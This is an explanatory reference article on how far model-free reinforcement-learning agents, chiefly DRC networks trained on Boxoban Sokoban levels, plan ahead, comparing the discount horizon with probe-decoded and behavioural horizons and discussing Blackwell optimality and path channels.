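# How far ahead model-free agents plan, and whether their training discount sets the distance

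## What are these agents, and what does it mean to say how far they plan?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Some of these programs include a planning algorithm that a programmer wrote, such as the tree search in a chess engine. Others consist only of a neural network, and a few of those networks work out future moves in their activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) well before making them. The best-studied one plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could read some of the network's box moves about 50 steps before they happened. Yet its training discounted future rewards at a rate that, by the usual rule of thumb,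 makes them count for only about 33 steps. It is an open question whether the discount determines how far such a network plans, and "how far" has at least three meanings here.

### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent keeps an internal state and chooses each action using a policy, which is a rule that maps the state to an action. The environment responds with a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. In Sokoban, each pass through the loop is one move, called a step, and each attempt at a puzzle is called an episode.

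The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The quantity it maximises, on average, is the discounted return:

G = Σ γ^k r_k = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r_k is the reward that arrives k steps from now, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 due in ten steps adds about 3.5 to the return, and the same reward due in twenty steps adds about 1.2. A reward's weight shrinks smoothly with delay and never reaches zero. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Sokoban network, used γ = 0.97, and later teams kept that value.

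These agents are trained with an actor-critic method. The network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the return from the current position. After a short stretch of play (20 steps in the Sokoban work), the training algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that followed each move, plus the network's estimate of the return beyond the stretch. If the total is higher than the earlier estimate, the algorithm makes that move more likely in similar positions. If it is lower, the algorithm makes the move less likely. The procedure does not require the network to plan, and the discount factor shapes the network only through these returns.

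Textbooks divide reinforcement learning into model-free and model-based methods. Model-free methods have no explicit model of how the environment moves from one state to the next, while model-based methods use or learn such a model in order to plan (*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, 2025). MuZero, a well-known model-based agent, learns a model of its game and uses it in a tree search before each move, comparing the predicted results of many lines of play. Other agents are hybrids. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) gave a network a learned simulator and let the network learn how to use the simulator's predictions.

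The label "model-free" describes what the designers built in, and a trained network may still contain something like a model. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a model-free Sokoban network and found weights that encode how each move changes position. The network learned this part of a transition model during training, without its designers building it in.

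### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls. If it steps into a box, the box slides one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The agent can't pull boxes. It solves the level when every box is on a target.

Because the player can't pull boxes, many mistakes are permanent. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example: a box pushed into a corner that holds no target stays there, and the level is lost. A push that looks like progress can also block the only route to another box, and a player without foresight may not find out until twenty moves later. In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that the general game is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of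 the input. Researchers have long used the game as a planning test and still do, for instance in *Looped Actor* (2026).

Most of the experiments use Boxoban, a large public collection of computer-generated levels that Guez and colleagues released. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, so the playable area is 8×8. The collection has three grades of difficulty:

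- The unfiltered set comes straight from the level generator, with 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing.
- For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network whose memory they wiped at every step, and kept only fresh levels that it failed ten times in a row.
- For the hard set they trained a larger network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels, and kept 3,332 medium-type levels that it also failed ten times.

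"Hard" therefore means hard for networks roughly like those under study. Hard levels tend to have longer solutions, but length is not part of the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues report a median solution of 30 steps on the unfiltered training set. At least half of those levels can thus be finished before a 33-step horizon would matter, so any claim about planning 50 steps ahead depends on the longer levels.

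The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level, gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and loses 1 for each box it pushes off. It also loses a small amount at every step, and evaluation stops after 120 steps. Guez and colleagues give this step penalty as 0.01, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues, who followed their set-up closely, used 0.1. The smaller figure may be a misprint, because Guez and colleagues describe their scheme as the one from the imagination-augmented agents, for which Weber and colleagues used 0.1. Guez and colleagues confirmed to Taufeeque's team that some parameter counts in their 2019 paper were misprints.

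The discrepancy matters for a question about horizons because the step penalty favors shorter solutions independently of γ. A 30-step solution that places each box once earns 14 points before step penalties. The agent loses 3 points at 0.1 per step, but only 0.3 at 0.01. At the higher rate, ten wasted steps cancel the reward for placing a box.

### The network

The architecture is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a network layer with a memory that it partly overwrites each time it runs. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a grid. In the versions discussed here, each layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the Sokoban board. The layer updates every square by the same learned rule, based on that square and its immediate neighbours. A channel is one of those 32 numbers taken across the whole board, so it has one value for each square.

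DRC(D,N) means D such layers, run N times for each move. In DRC(3,3), the version that most of the evidence is about, three layers run in sequence three times on the same view of the board, and then a small read-out network chooses the move. Each pass is called a tick. This gives [nine layers of computation] per move with only three layers' worth of weights. Two shortcuts help information travel. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, and every layer receives a summary of the whole board, so distant squares can affect one another without a signal having to pass through the squares between them.

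The memory also carries over from one move to the next, so the network can use the three ticks at step 2 to continue a route it partly worked out at step 1. Anokhin and colleagues point out that this helps when the next move is obvious, as in a corridor, because the network can use the computation there to work on the harder choice at the end.

These agents are tiny by the standards of current AI. The DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million parameters. After two billion training steps, it solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium validation levels. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, on boards without the outer wall and with a symbolic code instead of coloured pixels. It solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. The two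 groups ran much of their work concurrently and agree on the main points, but a number from one group does not necessarily hold for the other's network.

### From foresight in behaviour to plans in the network

Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, which would rule out a model-free network from the start. Guez and colleagues preferred to judge the network by its behavior. They asked what planning is good for and named three signs that a network has those benefits.

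A planner should cope with situations it has never met. After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels, against 96% for a much larger network without memory and 84% for an imagination-augmented agent retrained in the same framework. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. A planner should also learn from little data. When training was restricted to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, while the gap for the smaller DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. Finally, a planner should benefit from extra time to compute before acting. DRC(3,3) solved about 5% more medium levels when it was held still for a few steps at the start.

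These results alone do not establish that the agents plan, because a large enough set of rules of thumb could also generalise well. The benefit from extra time is harder to explain this way, since the board does not change while the agent waits. However, this benefit shows only that the network computes something useful during the wait. It does not show what the network computes or how many steps ahead any planning extends.

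Bush and colleagues therefore examined the network's internals. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and count an agent as planning if it forms plans, if it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if the plans influence what it does. The agent needs some way of predicting consequences, but not a separate world model. Researchers can test these conditions on a network's activations by looking for a representation of future moves, watching how it develops and whether bad plans get repaired, and then altering it to see whether the behaviour changes to match.

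The first step uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one particular fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent's next push of a box off that square would be up, down, left or right, or whether no such push would come later in the episode. Their smallest probe takes the 32 numbers stored at that square, computes a weighted sum for each of the five answers, and picks the answer with the largest sum. It has only 160 weights, too few to solve Sokoban by itself, so if it predicts well, the network must have done the necessary computation. As a check, they also trained probes on the raw board. Probes given a 3×3 patch of the board scored about 0.4 for each direction on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, while probes of the same size on the network's second layer scored about 0.93.

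Taufeeque and colleagues stress that a network can contain information that doesn't affect anything, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the agent uses what the probe extracts. They call a plan causally represented only if a simple probe can extract it and editing the activations changes the plan as expected from the probe. Both groups made such edits and were able to redirect the agent.

The network stores which way a box will leave a square, but it does not appear to store when this will happen, at least in a form a linear probe can find. Bush and colleagues tried to read the agent's action at each of the next ten steps from the whole board's activations, and did only modestly better than with the raw board. The number in a statement such as "readable 50 steps ahead" therefore comes from the researchers, who read the direction for a square first and then count how many steps the agent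 took to get there.

Planning also differs slightly from search, though measuring how far ahead an agent plans requires only that it has a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve "search" for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found no sign that their network attaches a value to rival plans, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues describe the same kind of network as doing something close to a bidirectional search, because routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and change course when they hit an obstacle. Much of this disagreement is about what "search" means. The later work on path channels supports parts of both descriptions. Routes do grow from both ends, and the network prunes dead ends, but where two routes conflict the stronger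 activation suppresses the weaker, with no evidence that the network explicitly compares scores.

### Three horizons

The following example, based on a type of level that Bush and colleagues built by hand, helps distinguish the meanings of "how far". A corridor has a single entrance, and the entrance square is a target. One box stands next to the entrance, with the agent beside the box. A second box and a second target are at the far end of the corridor. A myopic agent pushes the near box onto the entrance target, which takes one push and earns 1 point but blocks the corridor. The agent can then no longer reach the far box, so it can't earn the point for placing that box or the 10 points for finishing the level. It should instead push the near box out of the way, go in, place the far box on its target, and come back for the near box.

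**The discount horizon** describes how training weighed rewards. It is 1/(1−γ), or about 33 steps at γ = 0.97. It is the same for every board, and calculating it doesn't require running the network.

**The decoded horizon** is how many steps ahead a probe can read an action from the agent's activations. If the probe finds a right-pointing arrow at the far box before the first move, and the agent pushes that box right 25 steps later, then the probe read that push 25 steps ahead. Researchers repeat this over many moves and levels and report how often the probe is correct at each distance.

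**The behavioural horizon** is the furthest away a consequence can be and still change what the agent does now. One can find it by lengthening the corridor until the agent falls for the trap. If the agent pushes the near box aside when the far box is 10 steps away, but takes the point when the far box is 20 steps away, its behavioural horizon on such boards is between 10 and 20 steps.

These numbers need not agree. A network can represent the far end of a plan without acting on it. In the corridor levels, Bush and colleagues watched the planned route grow backwards from the far box towards the entrance. Until the route reaches the entrance, the network has correct arrows deep in the corridor, but its next move is still the fatal push. A probe could then find a long plan in an agent that behaves myopically. A probe may also get credit for predicting moves that were never in doubt, such as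 the last pushes of a box along a straight passage to the only free target.

The behavioural horizon can also be the longer one, so good long-run behaviour is weak evidence of a long plan. An agent that has learned never to push a box into an empty corner needs to look only one step ahead to avoid a mistake that might lose it the finishing reward 60 steps later. Imagination-augmented agents that simulated just five steps ahead solved 85% of their levels, against less than 60% for the standard model-free network, although the best agents needed about 50 steps per level on average. Weber and colleagues suggest that five steps are often enough to recognise a move that can't be undone.

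The discount horizon describes how much distant rewards count in training, while the other two describe what the trained network computes and does. With a low γ, distant rewards have little effect on training. But a DRC applies the same weights at every square, so a rule it learned for extending a route by one square, to reach rewards ten steps away, may keep extending the route well past ten steps. And a high γ cannot make a network hold a longer route than its memory and its few ticks per move allow.

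## How far ahead should an agent look, given its discount factor?

The figure of 33 steps is a sum of weights. Over all possible delays, the weights in the discounted return come to

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1−γ)

which is 33.3 at γ = 0.97. An agent that earns one point per step forever therefore has the same discounted return as an agent that gets 33.3 points at once and then nothing. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of series for an agent with a constant reward. Engineers often treat the sum as a horizon. For instance, *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of controllers for a detonation engine, sets γ so that 1/(1−γ) steps always cover the same stretch of physical time, however often the controller acts.

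If rewards kept their full value but the episode ended with probability 1−γ, or 3%, after every step, the agent would have probability γ^k of lasting long enough to collect a reward k steps away. Its expected total reward would then be exactly the discounted return, and the expected length of the episode would be 1/(1−γ), again 33.3 steps. Episode lengths would vary widely, though, and 22% of episodes would still be running after 50 steps.

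Each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same 3%, so there is no cutoff at the 33-step horizon. The weight halves about every 23 steps. It is 37% after 33 steps and 22% after 50, and it falls below 5% only after 98. More than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon.

Whether a distant reward should change a decision depends on what the agent would give up for it. A reward R at step T outweighs a reward r now if Rγ^T > r, which means

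T < ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ)

For γ close to 1, the right-hand side is roughly the discount horizon multiplied by ln(R/r). At γ = 0.97, it is worth waiting up to about 23 steps for a reward twice as large, and up to about 76 steps for one ten times as large.

### When a greedy push pays in Sokoban

Finishing a Sokoban level earns 10 points, and placing a box on a target earns 1. If a push puts a box on a target now but makes the level unsolvable, the agent gains 1 point and forfeits the 10 it would have earned by finishing at step T. The numbers below are this reference's own calculation from the published rewards and discount factor.

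Setting 10γ^T = 1 gives a break-even point of T ≈ 76 steps. If the agent could finish sooner, the greedy push lowers its discounted return. Step penalties raise the break-even point, because an agent that has locked the level keeps incurring them until the time limit. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a limit of 120 steps, the break-even point is about 82 steps. The patient agent also collects points for placing boxes before it finishes. In the two-box corridor level, counting those points raises the break-even point to at least 87 steps.

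| γ | Discount horizon 1/(1−γ) | Weight halves every | Weight left after 50 steps | Break-even for 10 points later against 1 now (no step penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 7 steps | 0.5% | 22 steps |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 14 steps | 8% | 45 steps |
| 0.97 | 33 steps | 23 steps | 22% | 76 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 61% | 229 steps |

At γ = 0.97 and the median solution length of 30 steps, the finishing reward is worth 4.0 points at the start of the level, four times what the greedy push earns. At 50 steps it is still worth 2.2 points, so discounting doesn't justify the greedy push on typical levels. It would at γ = 0.9, where the break-even point is below the median solution length. At γ = 0.99, the break-even point is past the time limit, so discounting alone never justifies the greedy push.

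A trained agent may still have reason to be greedy if it would probably fail anyway. If it would finish with probability p after waiting, then waiting is worth 10pγ^T. Ignoring step penalties, the greedy push has the higher expected return whenever p is below 25% for a 30-step solution, or below 46% for a 50-step solution. Without discounting, the threshold would be 10% at any distance. Early in training, when the agent rarely finishes long levels, its returns can favour the greedy push even though a competent player would do better by waiting.

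### Why many discount factors share one best policy

If the patient route is 50 steps long, the agent should choose it whenever γ is above about 0.955, so the best choice is the same at 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999.

*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) studies systems with finitely many states and actions, where one unit of income n days ahead is worth β^n, and treats the undiscounted case as the limit as β approaches 1. It shows that every such system has at least one policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Researchers now call such a policy Blackwell optimal.

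Brown University's lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* give a short proof that the ranking of policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Only finitely many policies choose their action from the current state alone, and for each γ at least one of them is optimal. For a fixed starting state, each policy's discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the return curves of any two policies either coincide or cross finitely many times. The ranking no longer changes after the last crossing. The range of discount factors therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) gave the name "Blackwell discount factor" to the threshold above which every discount-optimal policy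 is also Blackwell optimal.

The theorem applies to Sokoban, since each level has finitely many positions. The Boxoban collection is finite too, so the highest threshold among its levels is below 1 and works for all of them. A network can't represent every possible policy, but *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts Blackwell's argument to restricted sets of policies.

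Below the threshold, the best choice can change with γ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a minimal example. An agent at a fork can go left for 10 points immediately, or right for 200 points four steps later. Going right is worth 200γ⁴, which exceeds 10 once γ is above about 0.47. At γ = 0.5 the discount horizon is 2 steps, yet the best policy is to go right for the reward 4 steps away.

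Raising γ doesn't always favour the choice that looks more patient. In another fork from the same paper, left again gives a reward of 10 immediately, while right gives 50 after one step and then a loss of 50 one step later. Going right is best only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain. Grand-Clément and Petrik proved that, even with just two policies, which one is better can switch any number of times as γ rises.

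Blackwell's theorem also doesn't give the value of the threshold. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews and improves the known bounds. Even in problems with no randomness, the discount horizon at the threshold can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a discount factor of 0.97 is high enough for Sokoban.

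The discount factor can change which route is best, as this reference's own calculation shows. Suppose one route places a box at step 5 and finishes at step 32, while another places the same box at step 25 and finishes at step 30, with everything else equal. Without discounting, the shorter route scores 0.2 points more because it avoids two step penalties. At γ = 0.97, the longer route scores about 0.05 more because it collects the point for the box 20 steps sooner. Agents trained at 0.97 and 0.999 should still avoid the same traps on most levels, but they may have reason to place the boxes in a different order.

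### Other limits in training

These results concern the best possible policy, and training may find it more easily at some discount factors than at others. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) isolates the effect on training with a chain of 50 states that has a reward at each end, where always going left is the best policy at every γ. A learner that kept a separate value for every state did well at every γ. When neighbouring states shared parameters, final performance dropped sharply below some value of γ, and wider sharing raised that value. The paper attributes the drop to the difference in value between the best and second-best action, which at low γ varies greatly across states and becomes tiny far from the reward, so a learner with shared parameters can't represent it accurately everywhere. The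 experiments used methods that learn action values, whereas the Sokoban agents use an actor-critic method, but a convolutional network also shares parameters across positions.

A high γ also has drawbacks. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* explains that a longer horizon makes learning harder because more actions could have contributed to each reward. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends a γ at or above Blackwell's threshold but not too close to 1. Guez and colleagues chose 0.97 for reasons of this sort, not to specify how far the agent should plan. It made training more stable and raised average performance across runs, but slightly lowered peak performance.

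Three other settings limit what each update can teach.

The algorithm traces the effect of the network's weights back through at most 20 steps of memory, the length of one training stretch, or unroll. It therefore can't directly reinforce storing something at step 1 that becomes useful at step 30. But if the network learns to preserve a stored route from each step to the next, the same rule may preserve it for 50 steps. The 20-step limit also doesn't determine how distant a reward can count.

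**The λ-return.** Within a stretch, the algorithm can use the rewards from one, two or many steps before relying on the network's value estimate. The λ-return averages these options, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the longer ones count. Leaving aside a correction for slightly outdated data, a surprise k steps ahead shifts the target for the current value estimate by (γλ)^k times its size. Guez and colleagues used λ = 0.97, for which these weights add up to about 17 steps over an unlimited stretch. Taufeeque and colleagues used λ = 0.5, which gives about 2. Their agent still learned to solve nearly all the unfiltered test levels, so this short window alone cannot set how far ahead a trained agent plans.

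A time limit on episodes can restrict how far ahead an agent should look. Guez and colleagues capped episodes at 120 steps. Taufeeque and colleagues drew each training episode's limit at random between 91 and 120 steps, to keep the returns of different episodes from rising and falling together. If the algorithm treats the last position as final, rewards past the limit don't count, so the agent has no reason to look beyond it. If the algorithm instead adds the network's value estimate for that position, as van Seijen and colleagues do in the learning set-up they describe, the limit doesn't have this effect.

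The agent can learn from rewards beyond the 20-step unroll because the algorithm adds a value estimate at the end of each unroll, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose a level needs 60 steps. When the agent happens to finish it, the value estimates for positions in the last 20 steps go up. If a later unroll ends in one of these positions, its total includes the raised estimate even without the finishing reward, so the estimates for positions 20 to 40 steps from the finish go up too. A third round raises the estimates back to the start. Each round multiplies the value by γ^20, or 0.54, and three rounds give 0.16. This equals γ^60, the ordinary discount for 60 steps, so the unroll adds no further discount.

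*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) proves that even updates that look a single step ahead are enough to reach the exact optimal values in a problem without randomness. This takes finitely many updates, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof assumes a separate stored value for each state and action, whereas a Sokoban network has to estimate values for positions it has never seen. However, training corrects the network's estimates many times, since the two billion training steps of Taufeeque and colleagues amount to about 391,000 updates.

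Bootstrapping can teach the agent to avoid distant trouble only if the value estimates reflect that trouble. Suppose the agent makes a push that makes the level unsolvable, and 20 steps later the network still mistakenly gives the position a high value. The training signal from those 20 steps then doesn't penalise the push. In Sokoban, estimating the value accurately may itself take some foresight.

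### Three predictions

If a team trained the same network at several discount factors, three outcomes for its plans would be consistent with the arithmetic and the theorems.

γ may cap the plan. The network would then form plans up to some distance tied to the discount horizon and hardly any further, and raising γ from 0.97 to 0.985 would double that distance. Taufeeque and colleagues could read box moves about 50 steps ahead, which already counts against a cap at 33. It doesn't rule out a cap at a multiple of the horizon, such as the 76-step break-even point.

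γ may instead weight the plan gradually. Each further step of distance weakens the training signal by 3% at γ = 0.97 and by 1% at γ = 0.99. Distant parts of the plan would be less accurate, or would form later, with no sharp edge anywhere. A higher γ would flatten the decline, and the effect should be largest far from the present: at 50 steps, the signal would keep 61% of its strength instead of 22%.

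Or γ may stop mattering above a threshold, as Blackwell's result suggests. Agents trained at 0.97 and 0.99 would then have plans of about the same length, while an agent trained well below the threshold would be greedy. Some evidence from other kinds of agents fits this pattern. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a reward-only planner with one that also values information. On two tasks that require several observations before a decision, both planners were myopic at γ = 0.9 to 0.95. At 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often than the reward-only planner, by 7 and 22 percentage points, which matches the pattern without discounting. On a third task, both succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ tested. These agents plan by design, so γ affects their decisions directly. In a model-free network, γ acts only through training,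 and a threshold could come from a change in the best policy or from the kind of learning failure that van Seijen and colleagues found.

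## How many steps ahead can the Sokoban agent's plan be read from its activations?

If the discount capped the agent's plan at about 33 steps, a probe should predict moves accurately up to roughly that distance and poorly beyond it. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a probe's accuracy at each distance and found no such drop. Fifty steps before a push, the probe still gave the right direction at least 90% of the time. The strength of this evidence for planning depends on what the probe learned to detect and how many of those pushes one could guess from the board.

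### What the probes read

To make training data, the researchers let the agent play a level to the end, then labelled every square at every step with the direction of the next push off it, or "never" if no such push followed. Suppose a box sits three squares to the left of a target, and the agent arrives at step 40 and pushes it right three times. From the first step, the box's square and the two squares between it and the target are labelled "right". After the first push, the box's old square switches to "never", unless another box passes through later. The labels record what the agent did, even if it was a mistake, so a probe can score well by reading a plan that ruins the level.

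To label the agent's own movements, Bush and colleagues used the direction in which the agent next steps onto a square, while Taufeeque's team used the direction in which it next leaves. Bush and colleagues compared the two and found the direction of arrival moderately easier to read with their smallest probe. For boxes, the direction of departure was slightly easier. This fits the rules of the game, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. They also tried simpler labels that recorded only whether a box would be pushed or the agent would visit. Scores were only slightly higher, so the network seems to store the direction and not just the square.

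The two groups tested their probes on different levels. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 3,000 episodes from the unfiltered training levels and tested them on 1,000 episodes from new unfiltered levels. Each probe read one layer's memory after the last tick of a move. Taufeeque and colleagues used the hard levels, which greedy play can't solve. Their probe read the memory and output of all three layers, which comes to 192 numbers per square and 960 weights for the five possible answers. They held out a fifth of the time steps for scoring. Neighbouring steps from one episode may have been divided between training and scoring, which would inflate the score somewhat.

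### Scores on ordinary levels

Most squares never see another push, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right and tell us nothing. Bush and colleagues therefore computed F1 separately for each answer. F1 combines precision (of the squares where the probe answered "up", the share where a box did go up) with recall (of the squares where a box went up, the share that the probe found):

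F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe given only the raw contents of a single square scored 0.96 for "never" and zero for up, down and left. A probe given the network's second-layer activations at the same square scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for every direction.

One square of the raw board contains almost no information about where a box will go, so a probe on the network can easily outperform a probe on that square. The board-only probe kept improving as its view widened to 7×7 squares, while the probes on the network gained little, which suggests that the network stores the box's direction at the square itself. However, the board-only probes were all linear, and a short program that finds a route from each box to a nearby target would probably predict many more pushes than they can. The comparison doesn't show how close such a program would come to the probes on the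 network.

The agent's own path was harder to read, with scores of 0.80 to 0.84 per direction from a single square of the third layer. Bush and colleagues looked through individual boards and saw that most errors were in where the agent walks between pushes. They suspect that the network works out the boxes' routes before filling in the walking.

All these scores combine near and distant moves. The 1,000 test episodes averaged about 26 steps each (about 25,700 positions in total), so very few of the readings can have concerned a push 50 steps away. The scores are good evidence that the network represents a plan, but we can infer little from them about the plan's length.

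### What extra computation adds

Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. F1 rose over these ticks in all three layers, for both boxes and agent. The labels come from what the agent went on to do, so the stored plan was moving closer to the agent's eventual behaviour while the board stayed the same. The network learned to improve its plan during extra ticks within the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps.

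A rising score could mean that the plan was extending further ahead or that the network was correcting nearby arrows. The corridor levels, where a tempting push at the entrance cuts off a second box at the far end, help distinguish these possibilities. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels at each of four corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them.

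| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

(Their text gives the second length as 4, but they built no corridors of that length, so they almost certainly meant 6.) The agent needed about one more thinking step for every four additional squares of corridor. In five of the longest corridors, they drew the agent's planned path after each thinking step. Once the path extended back to the entrance, the planned first move changed from the fatal push to a harmless one.

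So extra ticks lengthen the plan, at least in a corridor. But 14 squares is far short of 50 steps, and a corridor leaves few possible paths.

### Reading pushes 50 steps away

The 50-step measurement comes from the May 2025 version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. Over all distances, their probe for box directions had an F1 of 86.4% on hard levels, compared with 72.3% for agent directions. For each push the agent made, they checked what the box probe had predicted at earlier and earlier steps. At 50 steps before the push, at least 90% of the predictions were correct. A reward 50 steps away keeps 22% of its weight at γ = 0.97, so the probe's accuracy falls far more slowly with distance than the weight of a reward does.

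The 90% covers only pushes, although the abstract describes it as predicting the agent's future actions. Between pushes the agent has to walk around boxes and walls, and the probe for those movements was clearly worse. Part of the gap may come from the label, since the team used the direction of departure, which Bush's team had found harder to read. The agent also crosses many squares several times in different directions, and the label records only the next crossing. Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it tends to walk in circles until time runs out, which may also be difficult to predict.

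Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the measurement on two other networks. DRC(1,1) has one recurrent layer, which runs once per move. Its probe read pushes well at short range but did worse than the DRC(3,3) probe at long range. The other network was a ResNet, a stack of convolutional layers without memory, so it has to work everything out from the current board at each move. Its probe was right about 80% of the time at 50 steps.

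| Network | Parameters | Memory between moves | Levels used to score the probe | F1 for box directions | Pushes read correctly 50 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 1.29 million | Yes | Hard | 86.4% | At least 90% |
| DRC(1,1) | 0.99 million | Yes | Medium | 72.3% or 60% | Fewer than for DRC(3,3) |
| ResNet | 3.07 million | No | Medium | 84.5% | About 80% |

The paper gives two F1 scores for DRC(1,1). The lower one accompanies a plot of how the score changes over thinking steps, where DRC(3,3) gets 84%, so the two scores may refer to different parts of the episode. The higher one equals the agent-direction score for DRC(3,3), which could be a coincidence or a copying error. By either score, DRC(1,1) did worse than DRC(3,3), even though its levels were easier.

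All three networks were trained for two billion steps with γ = 0.97, so the discount factor can't explain why their plans can be read to different distances. Architecture is the obvious possible explanation, but the probes differed too. The ResNet's probe took 1,024 inputs from across all its layers, about five times as many as the DRC(3,3) probe. The best probe on a single ResNet layer had an F1 of only 63.9%, which suggests that different layers hold different parts of the plan.

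The ResNet result also shows that a distant push can be readable even if the network carries no plan from one move to the next, because the ResNet computes its activations from the current board in a single pass. A high score at 50 steps in DRC(3,3) therefore doesn't by itself show that the network keeps a route in memory for 50 steps. The network could largely recompute its plan at each move.

Bush and colleagues found the same kind of square-by-square arrows in three more networks: a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, a DRC with nine layers and one tick, and a deeper ResNet. In the nine-layer DRC, only layers 6 to 8 represented box directions robustly. In the ResNet, readings of box directions improved until about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and readings of the agent's path until about the sixteenth. This is what one would expect if the network computes the boxes' directions before the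 agent's path. They didn't break these results down by distance.

### Path channels, which need no probe

A probe can combine many weak clues, including some unrelated to the plan. In their later work on DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues report that the earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with future moves. They found a more direct way to read the plan by inspecting all 96 channels of the network's hidden state by hand. They classed 59 as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements, and 29 that mix several directions. For example, a box-right channel is strongly active at the squares from which a box will later move right.

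The measure of how far ahead each channel predicts is AUC, the probability that the channel is more active at a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than at one where it won't. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The channels fell into two groups. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps away, and long-term channels do best from about 10 steps to about 50, or to the end of the episode.

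The long-term channels also store later moves that the box probe can't detect, because the probe's label for a square is only the next direction in which a box will cross it. Suppose one box will cross a square moving right at step 10, and another will cross it moving down at step 35. Until step 10 the correct label is "right", even if the network has planned both pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network does store both. The long-term channel for the second move is active well before the first move happens, and the short-term channel for the second move becomes active only after the first. The network thus roughly separates "soon" from "later", which is much less precise than a step number for each move.

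In their hand labels, 7 of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term, but only 1 of the 10 agent-movement channels is. This agrees with the probe results, in which the distant part of the plan is mostly about boxes and the agent's walking route becomes readable later.

The researchers then looked for similar channels in four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting points, this time using an automatic rule. A channel qualified if its AUC for some type of move was above 0.95, and it counted as long-term if it predicted moves 10 to 50 steps away and did better at 50 steps than at the next step. One network had two long-term channels and the other three had five each, alongside 26 to 31 short-term ones. This is good evidence that the training regularly produces channels specialised in distant moves. But because the rule itself uses 50 steps, the result doesn't independently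 support a range of that length. The automatic labels matched the hand labels only moderately well, with an F1 of 73.7% for the box and agent channels.

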